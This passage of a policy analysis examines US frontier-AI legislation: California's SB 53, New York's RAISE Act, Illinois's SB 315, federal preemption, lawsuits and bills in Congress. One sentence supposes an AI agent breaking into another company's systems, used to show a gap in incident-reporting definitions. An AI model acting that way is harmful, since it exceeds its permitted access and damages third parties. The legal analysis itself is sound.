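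Legal experts worry that a broad ruling for xAI could affect other transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. That would be most likely if the court held that information about an AI model isn't commercial speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes the institute's brief supporting California. Although the institute exists to defend free speech, it argues that states should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

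A win for California would help SB 53 but not fully protect it, because a framework contains more judgement than a summary of training data. The difference is like that between a manufacturer's account of how it prevents poisoning and a list of ingredients.

### The executive order and the task force

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and told federal agencies to act against state laws that conflicted with that policy. An executive order directs federal staff and cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one.

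On 9 January 2026 the Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force that the order required. The memo creating it says its sole responsibility is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* lists the possible grounds for a challenge: a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is overridden by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department is supposed to identify burdensome laws and refer them to the task force.

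Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the task force's position with the Clean Air Act, in which Congress itself restricted state rules on car emissions. No such statute supports the task force, so it has to persuade a judge in each case, using much the same arguments as a private company would. Creating the task force did not by itself change anyone's legal duties.

The memo's main complaint is that 50 sets of state rules make compliance hard, "particularly for start-ups". That complaint fits SB 53 poorly because the law reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The department could still sue, but it appears to have brought no case against the law as of mid-November.

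### The suits against Colorado's law

The administration's first formal challenge to a state AI law after the executive order targeted Colorado's, according to LexisNexis (2026). Colorado had passed a law in 2024 requiring developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the order had singled out the law, saying it "may even force AI models to produce false results".

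xAI sued first, on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined about two weeks later. xAI's complaint included a full dormant Commerce Clause claim. It said the law applied to any AI system that affected a single Colorado resident, wherever the company had built it, and that it failed the Pike test, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). This seems to have been new ground. When Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* surveyed the subject earlier, no court had yet had to decide whether such laws broke the dormant Commerce Clause.

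The Justice Department instead claimed that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by exempting AI systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* observes that the department did not mention effects on interstate commerce in its complaint or the task force in its press statement. The equal protection claim would not work against SB 53, which has no rules about discrimination and no such exemption.

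Opponents of Colorado's AI law got much of what they wanted without a ruling on whether it was constitutional. On 27 April, a magistrate judge approved a request from both sides to delay enforcement until after a ruling on whether to suspend the law, as Colorado Politics' *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reported. Colorado then repealed and replaced the law on 14 May, with a new compliance date of 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The lawsuits were not the only reason for the change, because legislators had already delayed the law once and a working group had proposed changes before xAI sued.

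### The Federal Trade Commission's statement

The executive order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain how that law might override state rules that alter AI models' "truthful outputs". The FTC issued a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026 and took comments until the end of the month.

Federal law bans deceptive business practices. The FTC (2026) argues that consumers expect an AI model to try to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers those answers towards some other goal is deceiving them, even if it does so to obey a state. It says a state law that requires such steering is therefore "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Its example was Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

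The FTC's proposed policy statement has little legal force. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the agency framed it as guidance, not a rule, so it would tell companies how the FTC reads the law but would not bind a court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, objects that the agency cannot override state laws when Congress has not done so, and that letting officials judge which AI answers are accurate enough would itself violate the First Amendment. The privacy group EPIC (2026) argues that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a consumer protection law.

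Even if a court accepted the FTC's theory, the theory would hardly affect SB 53. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the theory concerns undisclosed objectives. SB 53 does not dictate what a company's model should answer. A company's framework may lead its model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but the company has published the framework, and users can see the refusal.

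### Do companies wait for the courts?

Companies normally have to obey a law while they challenge it, unless a judge suspends it or the state agrees not to enforce it. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) explained that developers had to keep publishing their training data summaries after xAI lost its first attempt to block AB 2013. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) from CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law.

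A company that waits to challenge a law also has a harder time getting a judge to suspend it. On 27 July 2026, xAI sued over a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, five days before the ban took effect. It asked for urgent relief two days later, nearly three months after the governor had signed the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because of the delay, without discussing whether the ban was constitutional. SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months by mid-November, so a company seeking urgent relief from it would have to explain why it had not asked sooner.

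Legal doubt should matter most when compliance is expensive. Suppose a duty costs $10 million a year and a company that ignores it will pay $15 million if the law survives. A company that is certain the law will survive will comply, but one that thinks the law has a 50% chance faces an expected penalty of only $7.5 million and has a reason to wait. Doubt makes little difference to the publication duties in SB 53. A company that gave the law only a 25% chance of surviving would still face an expected penalty of up to $250,000 for not publishing a framework, and it would save almost nothing by taking down one it has already written.

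Anthropic and xAI published their frameworks after the executive order threatened state AI laws, and OpenAI published its own months after the task force began work. Colorado's law would have required much more, and xAI said it might have to redesign or retrain Grok to comply. But a lawsuit and an agreement not to enforce that law gave every company a good reason to delay changes. Legal doubt may also lead legislators who fear a lawsuit to write milder laws. The law firm Akerman describes Illinois's frontier AI measure as designed to avoid constitutional problems by relying on disclosure and private audits.

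### Rules made by someone else's voters

If AI companies follow SB 53 everywhere, people in Ohio will live with a rule from California, where they cannot vote for the legislators or the Attorney General. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued that the Constitution gave Congress national powers to keep the states in harmony and to deal with crises that affect the whole country. If advanced AI is dangerous on that scale, it looks like a matter for Congress.

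The objection is strong, as the spread of flame retardants in furniture showed. Supporting California's power is also easy for people who like the rule, but the same principle would let Texas use its large market to push companies towards practices that most Californians would hate.

But without SB 53, a few executives, most of them in California, would choose AI companies' safety practices on their own, and Ohio's voters would still have no say. SB 53 takes little from Ohioans, since it mostly gives them information about those choices and doesn't stop their legislature from passing its own law. Ohioans also help elect Congress, which can override a state AI law whenever it has the votes, and they have no such remedy against the executives.

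That answer works well for a disclosure law but would be much less convincing for a cap on AI research. A cap could delay useful products for people in every state, and Ohioans would have to wait for Congress to undo it.

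## Copying by New York and Illinois, and the bills in Congress

New York and Illinois have both passed laws that closely follow SB 53, but New York started with a stricter bill. Its legislature approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original act required yearly safety reviews and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the final version on 27 March 2026, replacing the original text with one much closer to California's and cutting the maximum penalties by nine-tenths.

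MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says New York changed who oversees the law to align with California. New York gained its first frontier AI law, but it was weaker than the version its legislature first passed. California's example was part of the reason, whereas the California effect usually makes other states' rules stricter.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The state House passed the bill unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. According to the Daily Herald, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. The table compares SB 53 with the final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and of SB 315.

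| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Framework and transparency reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
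| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years, with a share of the running costs | Every year, with a share of the running costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |

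Both states also copied California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, including their gaps. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems without injuring anyone, the break-in would be as hard to fit under New York's law as under California's. New York's law would give a company less time to report the break-in, but the company could still argue that it didn't have to report it.

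### What the copies add

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the three states have together set "a de facto national compliance standard". California had already set that standard for published frameworks before the New York or Illinois law was due to take effect. Those two laws matter more for enforcement, the survival of the rules and duties that California left out.

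Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. From 2027 New York's Attorney General can also seek them under that state's law, and from 2028 a company that breaks its own framework could face penalties in California, New York and Illinois. The combined maximum would be $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a repeated one, which is still little money for a large developer. More importantly, a company can no longer avoid enforcement by persuading a single official to leave it alone. This matters because California's budget depends heavily on AI companies.

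New York has also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office is funded by the developers it oversees. It can write regulations and, at its discretion, share incident reports with other governmental entities, so officials in Ohio might learn from New York about an incident that California had not disclosed.

Copying also protects the rules if California loses its law. If the Ninth Circuit decided that the state may not make companies publish safety frameworks, its decision would not bind the courts that cover New York and Illinois, although judges there would take it seriously because the laws are so alike. A ruling that SB 53 reached too far outside California would probably do less damage to New York's law, which applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. This protection is incomplete until 2028,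 because Illinois will not require a framework before then.

Leaving also becomes more expensive when New York and Illinois copy California's law. The three states have about 21 per cent of the American population. A company with $500 million in revenue, all from the United States and spread evenly by population, would lose about $105 million by leaving all three, compared with about $60 million by leaving California alone.

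So far the laws are compatible. A company can write one framework for all three states and organise its incident response around the shortest deadline. New York's 72-hour rule means the company has to investigate incidents faster everywhere, but it may not help California much, since the company could report to New York on the third day and to California on the fifteenth.

### Audits from a smaller state

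From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. SB 53 requires no such routine check. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents. Its report must state whether the company has substantially complied, including with its own framework, and describe any material departures. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

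An audit of this kind would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor could have read the internal assessments behind OpenAI's claim that the model needed no extra safeguards, and given an opinion on that claim. The auditor could not have stopped the release, and might not have published a report until months afterwards.

An auditor checks only whether the company did what it promised, so a company that promises little can pass easily, and publishing the results gives it another reason to promise less. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids either from having a financial interest in the other and payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still be lenient in order to be hired again.

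People in Ohio will be able to read these audits, and the company could not sensibly limit any resulting fixes to Illinois. An audit of the framework adds no cost per customer, so under the cost model the company's decision depends only on whether Illinois is worth keeping as a market.

Illinois has just under 4 per cent of the country's population, so the company with $500 million in revenue would take in about $18.5 million there. If it kept a fifth of that as profit, it would make $3.7 million and would stay as long as the audit cost less than that. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the same assumptions give a profit of about $150 million. In Wyoming, the smaller company's revenue would be less than $1 million, and it might well leave.

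Once a state is large enough that companies will pay for an audit to operate there, extra size adds little to its power to require one. California is about three times as large as Illinois, but SB 53 does not require audits. Illinois got a requirement because its legislators were willing to keep it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, reports that California and New York both dropped mandatory outside evaluations as their bills moved through the legislature, New York after fierce opposition.

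A state without the AI laboratories may find it easier to require audits, because it has fewer jobs and less tax revenue to lose if it displeases a developer. That would count against the idea that California leads because of its size. But Illinois added its audits to a framework that California had designed, and it did not face united opposition, since Mondaq reports that OpenAI endorsed SB 315.

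It is also too early to say that Illinois sets the national level. No developer has to undergo one of these audits until 2028, and California could act first if its legislators adopt the November proposal for state-licensed auditors. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for companies to use outside evaluators for their models in many cases. If American audits spread before 2028, Illinois's law will be only part of the reason.

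### The bill that failed in Utah

Utah's HB 286 used the same computing threshold as California's law and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Unlike SB 53, the bill would also have required a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors were likely to access. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican who used to work at Google.

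On 12 February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which had cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate.

Companies can therefore follow a state's law nationwide even when other legislatures refuse to pass it. Utah's bill failed, but Utahns can still read the frameworks it would have required, because SB 53 makes companies publish them. They did not get the bill's child protection plans, since no California frontier rule required them, and their state office will not receive incident reports.

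The White House letter probably helped defeat the bill, but we can't judge how much from one failure in one legislature. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary, with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027. All three states that have passed frontier AI laws had Democratic governors, so Utah would be a better test of whether such laws can spread beyond one party.

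CSIS gives another reason for caution about crediting California with the similarities between these laws. The same companies, academics and campaign groups advised several legislatures and helped write the EU code, and state lawmakers coordinated with one another. CSIS calls this "coevolution". It explains the general agreement on safety frameworks well, but copying seems a better explanation for why New York replaced much of its own text with wording that matches California's almost line by line.

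### Why companies supported the copies

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which states would first develop matching laws and Congress would then adopt their common parts for the whole country. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the foundation for a federal law and supports annual independent audits. OpenAI says that once Congress has acted, federal law should displace state laws that regulate the same frontier risks.

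In July, OpenAI's head of global affairs used *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) to set out the company's view of the states' role. Lehane wanted states to pass laws that "mirror one another", with published frameworks and risk assessments, incident reporting and audits. He warned against "policy creep" and said states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

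One explanation, from Vogel, is that exporters ask their own government for a strict rule because they already meet it and their rivals do not. A less flattering explanation is that companies accept a modest rule to prevent a stricter one. A company can have both motives, but they lead to different positions on whether states may later pass stricter rules. A company that only wants its rivals covered should not mind stricter state rules if its rivals must comply too, while a company that wants a cap will insist that states go no further.

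Anthropic's support for SB 53 in 2025 fits Vogel's argument fairly well. The company supported the bill without a guarantee that Congress would stop states from adding more requirements, although Shen and Lim note in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that it would have preferred a consistent federal approach. It had also offered legislators its own model law. CSIS counts that proposal among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared and was surprised that it left out security for model weights. So Anthropic was asking the government to require roughly what the company already did, and perhaps somewhat less.

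Vogel's explanation fits OpenAI's federal plan less well, because SB 53 already covers the company's main American competitors. A federal law with the same duties would require almost nothing new of them. Its main effect would be to stop California and other states from adding to those duties, which is a more convincing motive for the plan.

OpenAI's motive does not seem purely defensive. It also asked Congress to require a government evaluation of the most capable models before release, which no state law does, and in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. However, the federal evaluators in OpenAI's plan could recommend changes but not block a release, and the company could go ahead if they missed their deadline. OpenAI seems willing to accept more scrutiny from one government if fewer governments regulate it.

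The motives would be easier to tell apart if a federal bill set a minimum and let states exceed it. To support such a bill, OpenAI would have to give up the uniformity it has asked for. Its July article praised the House proposal when that proposal still restricted the states, so the article does not show which motive applies.

### Congress moves from a ceiling to a floor

Federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from going beyond the federal rule, or a floor, which displaces only weaker state rules. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with little federal law to replace it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

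The White House published its own framework for legislation on 20 March 2026, three months after Executive Order 14365. In it, the administration asked Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and to preempt state laws that the administration considered cumbersome. The framework was a short list of aims, so it had no effect on SB 53.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed proposal on 4 June. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have displaced for three years state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models, but not state laws about how people use or deploy them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize"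 the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards.

The draft borrowed much of SB 53, including the $500 million threshold and the definition of catastrophic risk, but set higher penalties of up to $1 million a day. A company that broke its framework for 30 days could have owed $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a court counted the whole lapse as one violation. California would have given up the power to improve its rules in return for a stronger federal version. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the existing floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling.

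On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It covers only developers of models above 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill preserves generally applicable law, rules for those who deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and states' purchasing decisions.

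The exception for generally applicable law matters to California because its lawsuit against OpenAI relies on two such laws. The word "new" might mean any obligation beyond the federal ones, or only those a state adopts later. Under the second reading, SB 53 could survive but an amendment to it would not. An emergency shutdown power or a cap on using AI to develop AI does not clearly fall within any of the three areas. Section 9(b) might therefore stop California from shortening its deadline for reporting incidents but allow it to pass the cap, which would be far more disruptive. Congress presumably did not intend that, and a court might read the areas broadly to avoid it.

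On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would make Section 9(b) a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place. She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

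### What each would do to California's influence

Suppose Congress required a yearly audit and reports within 72 hours, and California then wanted audits throughout development and reports within 48 hours. Under a ceiling, California could not require either. Developers everywhere would follow the federal rule, and the size of California's market would no longer matter in those areas. The state could still lobby Congress, and if the ceiling expired after three years, it could legislate again.

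A federal floor would leave California's influence almost intact. The state could require the extra audits, and a developer that trained one model for the whole country would have to let auditors examine that model. People in Ohio would get the federal minimum by law and, in practice, much of what California added. If California repealed its law, they would keep the minimum. A floor would probably protect them better than SB 53 does now, since a developer with an unusually strong reason to leave California would still face federal duties.

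A federal floor has a different effect on practices that companies can cheaply vary by state. If federal law set a minimum for whistleblower protection and California went further, a developer could follow the federal rule in Seattle and California's in San Francisco. The floor would then produce the varied state rules that industry complains about. For frontier models, a floor is more likely to produce one national practice at the level of the strictest state, which companies may dislike even more.

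Courts would also have to decide which laws are "more protective". A state deadline of 48 hours is plainly stricter than a federal one of 72. A state rule requiring a brief report within two days is harder to compare with a federal rule requiring a thorough one within two weeks. Companies would have some reason to delay expensive changes while they argued about such cases with states.

All three existing state laws let officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least equivalent, even if it does not require a report to the state. New York still requires a copy of the federal report. Illinois would also let a company meet its whole act by complying with a federal law, but only if that law also requires equivalent independent audits. Congress could use these clauses to spare companies duplicate paperwork without forbidding stricter state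 laws.

Congress could also follow the Clean Air Act and let only California write its own rules, so companies would face at most two sets. The House proposals have not done this. It might make little difference for models that are hard to split into separate versions for different states, because developers would probably follow California's rules everywhere anyway.

### The case for one rulebook

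The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argues for a single national standard. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

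About $561 billion of the $600 billion is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects if businesses adopt AI faster. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity. If the true effect on tax revenue were a tenth as large, the total saving would be about $95 billion. If state laws made some customers trust AI more and adopt it sooner, that could offset part of the expected revenue gain.

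The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging SB 53 and its copies. A hospital in Texas is unlikely to delay buying AI software because the developer had to publish a framework. Mondaq advises developers to build one compliance programme for all three states, which suggests that having three laws instead of one adds only a modest cost.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better case with other kinds of law. At a panel on 1 December, he described online safety rules that require a company to check users' ages but restrict the personal data it can use to do so, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). No single product can satisfy two rules that truly conflict. He added that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult. Frontier laws could create similar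 conflicts if states defined models or audits in incompatible ways. Schruers wanted agreement first on what an audit would measure, and suggested using established international standards.

Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Courts could then handle direct conflicts as usual, without a broad ban on state laws. If Congress did this, few states would have a reason to add to the federal standard, so companies would in practice have one standard, though a stricter one than industry wants.

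State legislators have also objected to losing the power to respond. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, predicting that the industry would "weaponize" it in court against other state measures. Fiefia, one of the signers, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The events of 2026 support his point, because a law frozen on 1 January could not have taken account of the Hugging Face breach until 2029.

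Fiefia nevertheless said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. SB 53 regulates catastrophic risk, and much of his own bill concerned it too. States could compromise by giving up regulation of catastrophic risk once Congress has passed a strong law on it. The disagreement would then be about how strong that law must be and whether states should have to wait for it.

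### The new Congress

Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and take over in January 2027. That makes a ceiling less likely and gives Trahan's floor a better chance of passing the House. But President Trump can veto the floor. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. The White House called Utah's bill unfixable, so it would probably not welcome a federal law that protects stricter versions of that bill.

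None of the three panellists in December predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year, although Schruers expected some movement. State legislatures may act sooner. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and Michigan and Massachusetts already have frontier bills. Michigan's bill would require audits, but as of June it was not close to passing.
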